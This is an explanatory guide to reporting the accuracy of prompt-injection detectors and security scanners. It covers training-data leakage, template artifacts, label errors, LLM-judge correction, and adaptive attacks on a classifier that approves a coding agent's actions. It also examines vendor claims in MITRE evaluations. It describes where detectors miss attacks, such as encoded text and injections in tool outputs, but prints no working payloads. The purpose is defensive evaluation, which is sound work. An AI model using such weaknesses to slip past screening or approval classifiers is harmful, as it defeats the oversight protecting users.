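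Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings by recall, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA did not help predict which would do better on AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with fifteen detectors. Rankings by false-positive rate agreed much better, at 0.67. A buyer can therefore learn something about false alarms from tests on another agent's tool outputs, but much less about recall.

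#### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's training examples are public, so Liu could search them for benchmark text. The examples included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half.

PIGuard's recall of 95.1% is for attacks from the test half only, so PIGuard had not trained on exact copies of them. Its recall was only slightly higher, at 97.9%, when Liu included both halves. The same generator produced all the attacks, and they go into the same kinds of document. Removing exact copies from a test set therefore doesn't make it a test of unfamiliar attacks.

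PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench it caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was new.

Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu found none of the attacks from the three sets in the parts of its training data most likely to contain them, and concludes that detectors work on inputs with the same form as their training examples. The results fit this explanation, but it rests on audits of only two detectors, because too little is published about the other thirteen to check them. Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard, which may account for some of its lead.

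Testing on more benchmarks does not help if they all have the same form. Waibl and colleagues ran PIGuard on two other public sets of injections, neither made of an agent's tool outputs. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. A scorecard with those two sets and BIPIA would show excellent recall on all three, but PIGuard would still be a poor choice for an agent like AgentDojo's.

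### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually combine several public datasets and set aside a random part for testing, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates results. The alternative is to train on every dataset except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset.

Fomin used 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples to train probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. With random splits, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. With whole datasets held out, it had an AUC of 0.912. For the four language models in the main comparison, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by very different amounts:

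| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Enron (ordinary business email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so the third row shows that the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. If a company bought a filter for its email assistant based on the first figure, and its email were as unfamiliar to the detector as Enron's was here, it would get about twenty times as many false alarms as it expected.

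One possible cause is that a detector learns to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset an example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so for those, recognising the dataset is enough to give the right answer. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text. Fomin also removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and the AUC hardly changed. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

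Only the developer can run this test, because it means retraining the detector once for each dataset. Goehausen and Sousa retrain theirs this way for every evaluation, and report that it does far worse than average on one benchmark, which is built around role-play. They also keep near-identical prompts on the same side of the split when they check for leaks between training and test data.

Another of Goehausen and Sousa's checks is much weaker than it looks. They shuffled the true labels, compared the detector's existing verdicts with the shuffled labels, and took the chance-level result as evidence that nothing had leaked. But any detector's verdicts would score at chance against shuffled labels, even if it had memorised the whole test set. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels can reveal some leaks. They say their software can do this, but they did not include it in the routine check.

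### Clues left by the way a test set was made

Using templates to multiply attack examples, or a language model to generate them, can leave clues that let a detector get the right answer without recognising the attack.

For example, 65.6% of CASCADE's test records are enclosed in one of five fixed wrappers. Four of the wrappers appear only around attacks, and each contains its own suspicious phrase. The fifth is neutral and appears only around harmless texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested a rule that uses only the wrapper, flagging any record that starts with one of the four attack wrappers. It had a recall of 72.84% and no false positives. The audit's simple rule engine, which has 93 patterns for spotting attacks, had lower recall and some false positives.

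Nearly every wrapped text also appears in the test set without its wrapper, so the researchers could measure the wrapper's effect on CASCADE's verdicts:

| The same texts, with and without a wrapper | Flagged without | Flagged with |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (747 pairs) | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Attacks (2,493 pairs) | 86.0% | 98.0% |

In both rows, the wrapper made CASCADE more likely to give the correct answer. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, its recall was 85.84% and its false-positive rate 21.13%, compared with 94.77% and 11.70% on the full set. A buyer who relied on the full-set figures but had traffic like the unwrapped texts would get nearly twice as many false alarms as expected. Even the results on the unwrapped texts may be slightly too favourable, because the developers had tuned CASCADE on the same records.

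Templates are still usable if the developer applies the same neutral ones to attacks and harmless texts, records which original each copy came from, and reports results for the unwrapped originals separately. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend publishing the score of a rule that uses only the template. Other simple rules are worth trying too, such as one that flags long texts, which will do well if the attacks are much longer than the harmless inputs. Goehausen and Sousa check for this length effect by computing the correlation between a text's length and the detector's score, and treat a value above 0.3 or below -0.3 as a warning. For detector A's encoded attacks, the obvious rule to try would flag all encoded text. If that rule gets perfect recall with no false alarms, the test needs some harmless encoded inputs.

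#### When removing the overlap hides its effect

CASCADE compares each input with a stored set of 561 distinct example texts, and 412 of those are also in the test set. When the researchers removed the shared records from the test set, recall rose slightly, to 94.94%, and the false-positive rate fell to 9.94%. The overlap therefore does not seem to have helped CASCADE.

But most of the shared records were unwrapped texts, on which CASCADE performed worst, so removing them also made the test easier. Among unwrapped attacks, recall was 92.4% for the 303 that were in the stored set and 83.2% for the 642 that were not. A developer checking for overlap should therefore compare shared and unshared examples of the same kind. Some flaws are harmless. More than a quarter of CASCADE's records were surplus copies of other records, and removing them changed recall and the false-positive rate by less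 than one percentage point.

#### Fingerprints of the model that wrote the examples

In Waibl and colleagues' first run, the small model Ministral 3B came top by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of harmful requests. They were suspicious because a related Mistral model had written some of those requests. Models leave statistical patterns in their text that a detector from the same family might pick up.

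The researchers used a model that was not under test to paraphrase the 380 synthetic requests, and Ministral's rate fell to 94%. No other system's score changed much, so the paraphrasing probably didn't just make the requests harder to judge. The synthetic requests were only about a third of the harmful ones, so their detection rate must have fallen by roughly nine points. The researchers did not test for the fingerprint directly, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. Scorecard writers can warn readers of the risk by naming the model that generated the examples and saying whether the detector is built on a related one.

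### Wrong labels

Suppose that 0.5% of the examples labelled harmless in a test set are really attacks. A perfect detector would flag them all, so its scorecard would show a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A worse detector that missed them could show a rate of 0%.

Suppose 0.5% of the inputs labelled harmless in detector A's test, or 25 inputs, are really attacks. If detector A flagged 23 of them, it would have raised only 77 real false alarms, and its true false-positive rate would be about 1.5% instead of 2%. The result for ordinary chat is even more sensitive to labelling errors, because eight mislabelled attacks could account for all 8 flags in its 4,000 inputs. To demonstrate a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a team needs labels that are wrong much less often than once in a thousand. Errors in the other direction limit measured recall. If 2% of the inputs labelled as attacks are harmless,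 a perfect detector will score 98%.

Developers often inherit label errors from public datasets. CASCADE's records kept the labels of the collections they came from. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of its apparent false alarms, four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe, but one had been wrongly labelled benign even though it was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. Goehausen and Sousa search for near-identical prompts that have opposite labels in different datasets, and relabel them by hand.

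Automatic labelling can fail on a larger scale. Liu first labelled a tool output as an attack if it contained the planted text word for word. AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long text, so the search missed every output that used one of the three attack templates and labelled it harmless. Any detector that caught those attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms. Liu fixed this by running each tool call with and without the attack and labelling the output as an attack if the two results differed.

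#### Checking a sample

A search for wrong labels that covers only the detector's errors finds the cases where the label was wrong and the detector right, but misses those where both were wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, searched this way on five benchmarks and attributed a substantial share of the apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels. The paper infers that the classifier's true false-positive rate is lower than its benchmark score. This may be right, but reading only the errors could hardly have led to any other conclusion.

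Suppose that detector A's developer rereads all 100 false alarms and finds that 20 were attacks. Correcting those labels lowers the false-positive rate to 1.6% (80 of 4,980) and raises recall to 92.1% (1,400 of 1,520). The developer then rereads a random 490 of the 4,900 harmless inputs that the detector let pass, and finds five attacks. That suggests the detector missed about 50 attacks among all 4,900. Counting them lowers recall to about 89% (1,400 of 1,570). Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 91%, but it is probably below the original 92%.

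The developer should check the attack examples in the same way, sampling both those the detector caught and those it missed. Reviewers shouldn't know what the detector decided, since that could sway them in borderline cases, and it helps if they did not build the test. Waibl and colleagues checked their own synthetic examples and list the lack of independent labelling among their study's limitations.

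#### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Many teams use a language model to label examples or to decide whether an attack succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model's judgments with 600 human labels. The model marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the total. Let θ be the true share of attacks that succeeded, *q*₁ the share of successes that the judge recognises, and *q*₀ the share of failures that it recognises. The judge will report success in a share *p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) of cases. Solving for θ gives

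θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With Timm and colleagues' error rates, *q*₁ is 0.764 and *q*₀ is 0.977. If this judge marked 50% of attacks as successful, the corrected share would be 0.477/0.741, or 64%. If it marked 2.3% as successful, the corrected share would be zero, because it would mark that many as successful even if every attack had failed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, with an interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. For 1,000 cases and 600 human labels, split evenly between successes and failures, their variance formula gives the corrected 64% a margin of about six percentage points either way, compared with three for the uncorrected 50%. Nearly all the uncertainty from the human labels comes from estimating how often the judge misses successes,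 so any further labelling should focus on real successes. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which labels are most needed.

The correction helps little when the target behavior is very rare. Nearly everything the judge flags will then be a false alarm, and a tiny error in the estimate of *q*₀ will throw the corrected rate far off. A team estimating its base rate this way needs people to read the flagged cases.

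The correction can also mislead in comparisons, because a judge may be more accurate on one system's outputs than on another's. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge normally recognises 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it is three points worse at recognising good outputs from the new version of a system, a real improvement of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. One set of human labels for both systems would not reveal this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators justify sharing labels between systems, and report the judge's error rates, the number of human labels and what the interval covers.

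### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Every recall figure in this section so far comes from a fixed set of attacks that were not written to beat the detector under test. An adaptive attack is designed against that detector. An attacker who can adapt can also use the fixed attacks, so recall on a fixed set is at best an upper limit on recall against a determined attacker. Liu describes the study's detection rates as upper limits for this reason. Fomin warns that a detector can do well on held-out datasets and still be easy to evade on purpose.

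In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 0.00% success rate for prompt injections in a commissioned test of this mode. However, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

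The two results are compatible. The commissioned test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks optimised against an older model that was not in the test. It therefore measured how well those attacks carried over to newer models. Repeated runs don't add examples, so the effective sample size was 72 rather than 720. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the success rate for attacks of this kind could still plausibly be as high as 4%.

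An adaptive test also produces attacks that the developer can use to improve the detector, but once used, they no longer measure it fairly. Anthropic handled this soundly with its auto mode classifier. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and shared a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen it. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks used to improve the classifier. A scorecard should give the rate for the unseen attacks alone.

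Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses. Many real attackers reuse published tricks, so recall in everyday use may well be higher than in an adaptive test. A scorecard should therefore give fixed and adaptive results in separate rows. The adaptive row should include whether the attacker could see the detector's scores, only its verdicts, or neither, and how much time or how many attempts the attacker had. If nobody has run an adaptive test, the row should be marked as untested.

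### Provenance columns

Readers can't see most of these problems in a table of recall figures, but a few extra columns let them check. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose several of these columns in a reporting checklist and point out that developers already have most of the information. The example entries are for detector A's encoded attacks, and both the entries and the detector are invented.

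| Column | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what produced the examples, and when | Written by the developer, March 2026; no generating model |
| Originals and copies | How many separate texts the examples come from | 10 requests, each encoded in 5 ways |
| Training overlap | Whether the detector trained on these examples, this dataset or the same generator | No exact copies; same encoding program used for training |
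| Form | What the detector received, and whether the product will send it the same thing | Typed prompts; no encoded tool outputs |
| Labels | Who checked them, how many, and how many were wrong | 50 of 50 checked by a second person; 0 wrong |
| Attack type | Fixed or adaptive, with the attacker's access and effort | Fixed; no adaptive test |

The table would not fit beside every row of a one-page scorecard, so the developer can put short codes in each row and the full entries below. From this table, a reader would learn that the 40% recall was measured on ten requests, and that it may be too high for new encodings because the detector was trained on output from the same program that produced the test requests.

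"Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and for training overlap the entry often will be "unknown". A buyer can avoid possible overlap by writing new attacks after the detector's release and planting them in the tool outputs of the buyer's own agent. The test doesn't always need to be large. Twenty examples would be enough to show a difference as wide as PIGuard's, which had 95% recall on one benchmark and 2% on another.

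## What to leave out of a scorecard

A draft scorecard may contain items included mainly because they look good. One way to find them is to ask whether an item would look the same if the detector were much worse at something the buyer cares about. If so, a more informative item should replace it.

| Remove | Failure it can hide | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score without a count | The test was too small to find errors | The count and the highest error rate that is still plausible |
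| A corpus size that includes unusable items | Few examples support the claim | The number of scored examples in each class, with exclusions listed separately |
| Decimals finer than the interval | The rate is only roughly known | A rounded rate with its count and interval |
| Traffic-light colours without stated cut-offs | The writer has chosen to tolerate a weak class | Each class's floor, and whether the class met it |
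| The best of several configurations | The version on sale performs worse | The version on sale, and the number of versions tried |
| A comparison with chosen rivals | Better products are missing | Every detector tested, or the rule for choosing them |

Composite scores printed without their parts belong on the list too, as does the area under the ROC curve.

Unnecessary decimals are the easiest thing to leave out. Detector A's recall on 50 encoded attacks can change only in steps of two percentage points, and its interval runs from 28% to 54%, so "40.0%" is no more informative than "40%". Even the class average of 77.0% is uncertain by about four points either way. Whole percentages are enough for most rows, although rates below 1% need a decimal or two. Readers who want more precision can calculate it from the counts.

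Colours depend entirely on the cut-offs, as detector A's results show under two schemes:

| Attack class | Recall | Green from 90%, amber from 70% | Green from 75%, amber from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 97% | Green | Green |
| Indirect injection | 75% | Amber | Green |
| Encoded text | 40% | Red | Amber |
| Data exfiltration | 96% | Green | Green |

The second scheme has no red because its cut-offs fall exactly on the two worst results. Colours are harmless if they mark floors the deployer set before the test and the numbers appear beside them.

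Reporting only the best of several configurations overstates performance, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries five versions of detector A, each with a true recall of 40% on encoded text, and tests each on a different set of 50 attacks. The best of the five will score about 48% on average. Taking each figure from a different configuration is worse. A brochure that combined detector A's 92% recall with the 0.1% false-positive rate of its higher threshold would describe results that no configuration achieves together.

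A vendor that ranks fourth of six can come first in a three-way chart by choosing which rivals to include. The settings matter as much as the choice of rivals, because a vendor may tune its own product and leave the others at their defaults. A fair comparison tests all the products on the same inputs at similar false-positive rates, and gives each product's version and test date.

### A claim of zero false positives

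PkgRadar scans open-source packages for malicious code before a company's build system installs them. Its advertising illustrates the first two items in the table, although PkgRadar isn't an AI security system. Its *Accuracy* page, dated August 2026, advertises 100% precision, zero false positives and a corpus of 11,519 packages.

PkgRadar could not unpack 6,329 of the 11,519 packages in its corpus, more than half. Of the 5,190 it could unpack, 5,033 are malicious and 157 are harmless. Its claim of zero false positives therefore rests on 157 packages, and by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1.9%. Its 100% precision is even less informative, because about 97% of the usable packages are malicious and a scanner that flagged all of them would have 97% precision.

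Zero is also the only result PkgRadar could have reported, because it does not release a rule change that causes a false positive on the corpus. When it fixes a false alarm, it adds the package to the corpus. This is a sensible way to stop old mistakes from returning, but PkgRadar calls the corpus "held-out", which normally means the data played no part in development. The rule of three assumes fresh examples, so even 1.9% is not a reliable upper limit for new packages of the same kind.

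On the other hand, PkgRadar chose the 157 packages because they look suspicious, so its false-positive rate on ordinary packages is probably lower. It also scanned about 3,000 of the most downloaded packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The scanner now flags seven of them, all of which were compromised. The same check earlier produced two false alarms, which PkgRadar fixed. If both were among the 3,000, the rate before the fix was about 0.07%, with an interval of 0.02% to 0.24%. That earlier rate is a better guide to new packages than the rate of zero recorded after the fix.

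PkgRadar discloses all of this and warns that its precision is not a universal guarantee. The trouble is which figures it puts first. A fairer version would be:

> PkgRadar's code checks flagged 62.5% of 5,033 known malicious packages (95% interval 61–64%). In a scan of about 3,000 popular packages, they raised two false alarms (about 0.07%), which we have since fixed. We release a version only if its checks block none of our 157 difficult harmless test packages, so that result does not estimate the error rate on new packages. We could not unpack another 6,329 packages and left them out of these figures.

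Only PkgRadar can supply two missing details. It does not report how many of the 6,329 packages were malicious. If all of them were, and the scanner would have let them through, its recall would be 28%. PkgRadar also has a "review" verdict for weaker signs of malice. The zero counts only blocked packages, and buyers need to know whether the 62.5% also leaves out packages marked for review.

### MITRE's results and the vendors' 100%

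MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test products that watch a company's computers for intruders, and MITRE publishes detailed results but no overall score. Each year, it imitates known hacking groups in a test network and records what each product detects or blocks at every step. Vendors choose whether to take part. MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations* states, "There are no scores, rankings, or ratings." Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that the results should help organisations see which tools suit their own systems.

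Vendors calculated scores anyway. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in 2023, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. The vendors differed on whether to count a step as covered if the product logged it without raising an alert.

#### Measuring false alarms

MITRE Engenuity (2024) told prospective participants that it would tighten the test by adding harmless background activity, measuring false-positive rates and no longer counting logged data as a detection. That year it also began to publish the number of alerts each product raised. The vendor ESET describes these changes as a response to products tuned to "detect everything".

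They immediately changed how the results looked. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, which means their products were more likely to flag a harmless step than a malicious one. He also described products with 100% detection and a 90% false-positive rate, which would have looked perfect under the earlier rules. The harmless steps were designed to trigger false alarms, so false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary office activity.

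Alert counts can show that a product raises more alerts than its user can handle, even when the alerts are correct. Forrester, a research firm, found that one vendor raised over a million alerts in three attack scenarios. The number of high- or critical-severity alerts ranged from under 10 to over 5,000 across vendors.

In *The Numbers Game*, Zugec (2024) reported that his company, Bitdefender, had 91% coverage with six false positives. He also compared Bitdefender's average of three incidents per scenario with an average of 35,000 for other products, and gave the others' median, 209, in brackets. The median is the fairer comparison because a few extreme products pushed up the average.

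#### Four perfect results in 2025

After the 2025 round, CrowdStrike (2025), Cybereason, Cynet (2025) and Sophos all announced 100% detection. That round included a protection test made up entirely of harmless activity, so the right response was to block nothing. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it.

| Vendor | Announcement | Detail behind it |
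|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 100% detection, 100% protection, zero false positives | Its detection chart counts results after all runs, including those after configuration changes |
| Cybereason | 100% detection, zero false positives | It blocked harmless activity in the protection test; elsewhere the announcement claims only "minimal" false positives |
| Cynet | 100% detection and protection, no false positives | It blocked harmless activity in the protection test |
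| Sophos | 100% detection | A footnote attributes this to the run after configuration changes; 86 of 90 steps got the top rating |

Cynet's claim may be accurate for the detection tests. On its website, Cynet limits the claim to "detection false positives" and says it ignored all 17 harmless steps in those tests. But with 17 steps, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 16%. In the press release, Cynet also claims a third consecutive year without false positives, although MITRE only began measuring them in 2024.

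ESET published a detection score of 66.67% beside its 100% protection score. It argued that labelling every minor step of an attack creates work for analysts without making customers safer. That argument suits a vendor with a low detection score, but readers can judge it because ESET published the number. The score matches 60 of 90 steps, so the two decimals add nothing. If those steps were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would be 56% to 76%.

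#### What withholding a score achieved

Techzine counted 30 vendors taking part in 2022, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The new measures may have contributed to the decline, since MITRE announced them before entries closed for the 2024 round. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks said they were skipping 2025 to concentrate on their products. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, conceded that the test may have become too hard. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the alert counts and the new cloud scenarios. A CrowdStrike engineering director called the tests "vendor theater". CrowdStrike advertised its perfect result a few months later.

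The departures also make the results harder to interpret. Techzine reports that two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024, whereas the average detection rate in 2025 was almost 100%. Some of that rise probably came from weaker products leaving, and MITRE also tests against different hacking groups each year.

MITRE gave no score, so it did not have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. Its detailed results also allowed Forrester to check the vendors' claims. But vendors still competed to claim 100%. Each could choose the run, the rating and the tests that went into its figure, and there was no official figure to compare it with. Forrester says that many security staff struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE does not say which outcomes are better. The evaluations also have no published pass mark, unlike the safety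 certificate to which a MITRE vice-president, quoted by Trifiletti, compares them.

An official score would not have ended the gaming, since Techzine reports that vendors chose unrealistic settings to suit the 2024 criteria. A tester can set rules for the figures vendors quote without ranking products. For example, it could require any vendor that quotes a detection rate to use the first run and print the false-positive rate beside it. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertises the 2026 round as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". MITRE may be moving toward such rules, since a scoring framework need not lead to a ranking.

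### What must stay

Editing can also remove too much. Four kinds of entry should survive even if they make the detector look bad:

- **Failed classes.** Detector A's row for encoded text stays, with its count (20 of 50) and the floor it missed. The developer may add an explanation, as ESET did, but not substitute one for the number.
- **Untested classes.** If nobody has tested detector A in Hindi, the scorecard needs a row marked "not tested", because readers may assume that a missing row was unimportant. MITRE's protection tests are optional, and ESET says that nine vendors took them in 2025, so the absence of a protection score can simply mean that a vendor opted out.
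- **Exclusions.** Timeouts, unreadable files and discarded tests stay, with the reason and the number. MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests in 2025 because it was hard to distinguish the attack from legitimate administration. CrowdStrike mentions this below its chart.
- **Results that worsened.** Suppose a new version of detector A catches 28 of the 50 encoded attacks, up from 20, but only 138 of the 200 indirect injections, down from 150. A customer whose agent reads web pages may want to keep the old version, and can't know this from a list of improvements.

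If space is limited, the developer can shorten the rows for classes that passed comfortably, because those rows are the least likely to change a decision.

### Whether to name the weak classes

Leaving out a row that shows 40% recall on encoded text gives detector A little protection, because encoding is a well-known trick and the weakness is easy to discover. Someone who sends three encoded attacks has a 94% chance of getting at least one past the detector, if the attempts are independent. Security teams sometimes object that publishing the row shows attackers what to try, and it does save attackers some effort.

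Keeping a detector's weak classes secret is more useful when attackers can't easily test the detector themselves. An outsider who plants instructions in documents for a company's internal agent may never learn which ones the detector caught. Testing is also difficult if the product closes an account after one flagged message. In these cases, a published list of weak classes could save an attacker a lot of work.

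However, keeping the weakness secret harms customers, because a scorecard that reports only "92% recall" gives them no reason to guard against it. A company that knows the system misses encoded attacks can decode text before screening it, refuse encoded input, or require a person to approve the agent's riskier actions.

Most of the conflict disappears if the developer separates the existence of a weakness from the means of exploiting it. "20 of 50 encoded attacks flagged" helps a buyer a great deal and an attacker a little. The 30 prompts that got through help an attacker far more, and most buyers don't need them. The developer can therefore release the information in tiers:

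| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, independent tester and any responsible regulator | The successful attacks and full test records | As soon as someone finds the weakness |
| Customers and serious buyers, under a confidentiality agreement | Results for narrower techniques, such as Base64 and ROT13 separately, and ways to reduce the risk | Before they deploy or buy |
| Public | Every class's count, rate and floor, without working examples | When the scorecard appears |

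PIVOT, a new British testing programme for security products, also releases its findings in stages. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the testing company, SE Labs, will show vendors the gaps in their products before publication, and that analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the underlying evidence. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027. Without outside review, the public has only the tester's word for whatever it can't see. Vendors may fix the gaps before January, so the published results should state which version SE Labs tested.

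The name of a class can occasionally reveal the attack, if the technique is new and simple enough to copy from a short description. The developer can then withhold the name while it works on a fix. It is better to keep the row, print "Unnamed class: 20 of 50, below its floor", and give a date by which the developer will publish the name, whether or not the fix is ready. Without a date, the developer could keep the name secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix the weakness. If the developer deleted the whole row, anyone could recover the missing 20 of 50 by subtraction, because Detector A's headline is 1,380 of 1,500 and its other three attack classes add up to 1,360 of 1,450. Removing the class from the totals as well would raise the class average from 77% to 89% and mislead buyers.

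## Presenting the scorecard to a sceptical reviewer

The edited scorecard should fit on one page. The example below is for a reviewer at the company whose agent mostly reads web pages and files. Detector A's class counts are the same as before, but the version, dates, floors and delays are invented for this example. The page uses both of detector A's thresholds. The product blocks inputs that score above the higher threshold and holds those that score between the two until a person decides.

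### The finished page

> We tested detector A 2.3 for the research agent in English on 14 September 2026, with thresholds frozen at 0.50 (hold) and 0.85 (block). It flagged only 20 of 50 encoded attacks and 150 of 200 injections in tool outputs. Its average recall over four attack classes was 77%. We expect it to flag about 3.3% of inputs on harmless traffic like the agent's in July.

| Attack class | Examples | Blocked | Held | Recall (95% interval) | Floor |
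|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 50 | 5 | 15 | 40% (21–63%) | 80%: missed |
| Indirect injection in tool outputs | 200 | 85 | 65 | 75% (69–80%) | 80%: missed |
| Data exfiltration | 250 | 210 | 30 | 96% (93–98%) | 80%: met |
| Direct injection | 1,000 | 900 | 70 | 97% (96–98%) | 80%: met |
| *Total* | *1,500* | *1,200* | *180* | | |
| Attacks in other languages | 0 | – | – | Not tested | – |
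| Adaptive attacks | 0 | – | – | Not tested | – |

| Benign class | Examples | Blocked | Held | FPR (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-related questions | 200 | 3 | 41 | 22% (17–28%) | 10%: missed |
| Tool outputs | 800 | 2 | 46 | 6% (4.6–7.9%) | 1%: missed |
| Ordinary chat | 4,000 | 0 | 8 | 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) | 1%: met |
| *Total* | *5,000* | *5* | *95* | | |

| | |
|---|---|
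| Summary | Class average recall: 77% (71–83%), each class counting equally. Lowest class: encoded text, 40%. FPR: 3.3% (2.5–4.1%), weighted 50% chat, 49% tool outputs and 1% security questions. |
| Review load | Of every 1,000 harmless inputs, the product holds about 31 and blocks about 1.4. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, about 3% of blocks will be correct. |
| Delay | Median 40 ms, 95th percentile 180 ms, one request at a time. Sixty inputs timed out (20 attacks, 40 harmless). The product lets these through, so they count as not flagged. |
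| Test set | The developer ran the test. Direct and exfiltration attacks come from public collections, with unknown training overlap. The encoded attacks are 10 requests in 5 encodings, from a program also used for training. |
| Decisions before the test | The company set the floors on 3 August. The developer fixed the classes the same day, and chose the thresholds on 20,000 other harmless inputs. |
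| Known gaps | No harmless encoded text and no encoded tool outputs. |

The claim comes first because some readers will read no further. The claim opens with the two worst attack results because a reviewer will look for the weakest class anyway, and has less reason to suspect a developer who has already pointed to it. Both class tables list results from worst to best for the same reason.

Detector A misses four of its seven floors, so the developer can't reasonably ask for approval to use it as the only protection when screening this agent's inputs. The developer could ask for narrower approval, such as for screening only typed messages. It could also propose a system that decodes text before screening and has a person approve payments and outgoing email.

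The summary figures follow the class results so that readers can see what went into them. The scorecard gives the wider interval for encoded text because the 50 attacks are copies of only ten requests. Using this interval raises the uncertainty in the class average from about four points either way to six, though both intervals are rough with so few requests.

A scorecard needs two figures for delay because an average or a median can hide a slow minority of requests. With its added language model, CASCADE had a median delay of 34 milliseconds, but its 95th percentile was 3.3 seconds. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş explain that only about a third of requests went to the added model. Test conditions also affect delay, so Waibl and colleagues sent requests one at a time from the same rented machine to make their timings comparable.

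The page also names who ran the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists conflicts of interest among the minimum that evaluators should disclose, along with the test's purpose and method, the system's version and settings, and the limits of the results. Detector A's developer tested its own product, which gives the reviewer a reason to check the figures but doesn't make them wrong.

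### The questions that do most damage

A question does more damage when more of the page depends on the answer. This table puts the likely questions in roughly that order:

| Question | What a bad answer undermines | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the system we would run? | Every figure | The version and thresholds recorded with each verdict, and a rerun of stored inputs that gives the same scores |
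| Did the detector train on these attacks, or on similar ones? | Recall | A search of the training data, and results on attacks written after the detector's release |
| What did you decide after seeing the results? | The classes, thresholds and floors | Dated copies of all three from before the test |
| What happens when someone tries to beat it? | Recall against a determined attacker | An adaptive test, with the attacker's access and effort |
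| Does the test resemble our traffic? | The false-positive rate and review load | Results on a sample of the company's own harmless inputs |
| Who checked the labels? | Very low false-positive rates and very high recall | A second person's check of a random sample |
| Could this be luck? | Small differences between classes or versions | Counts, intervals and the number of independent examples |

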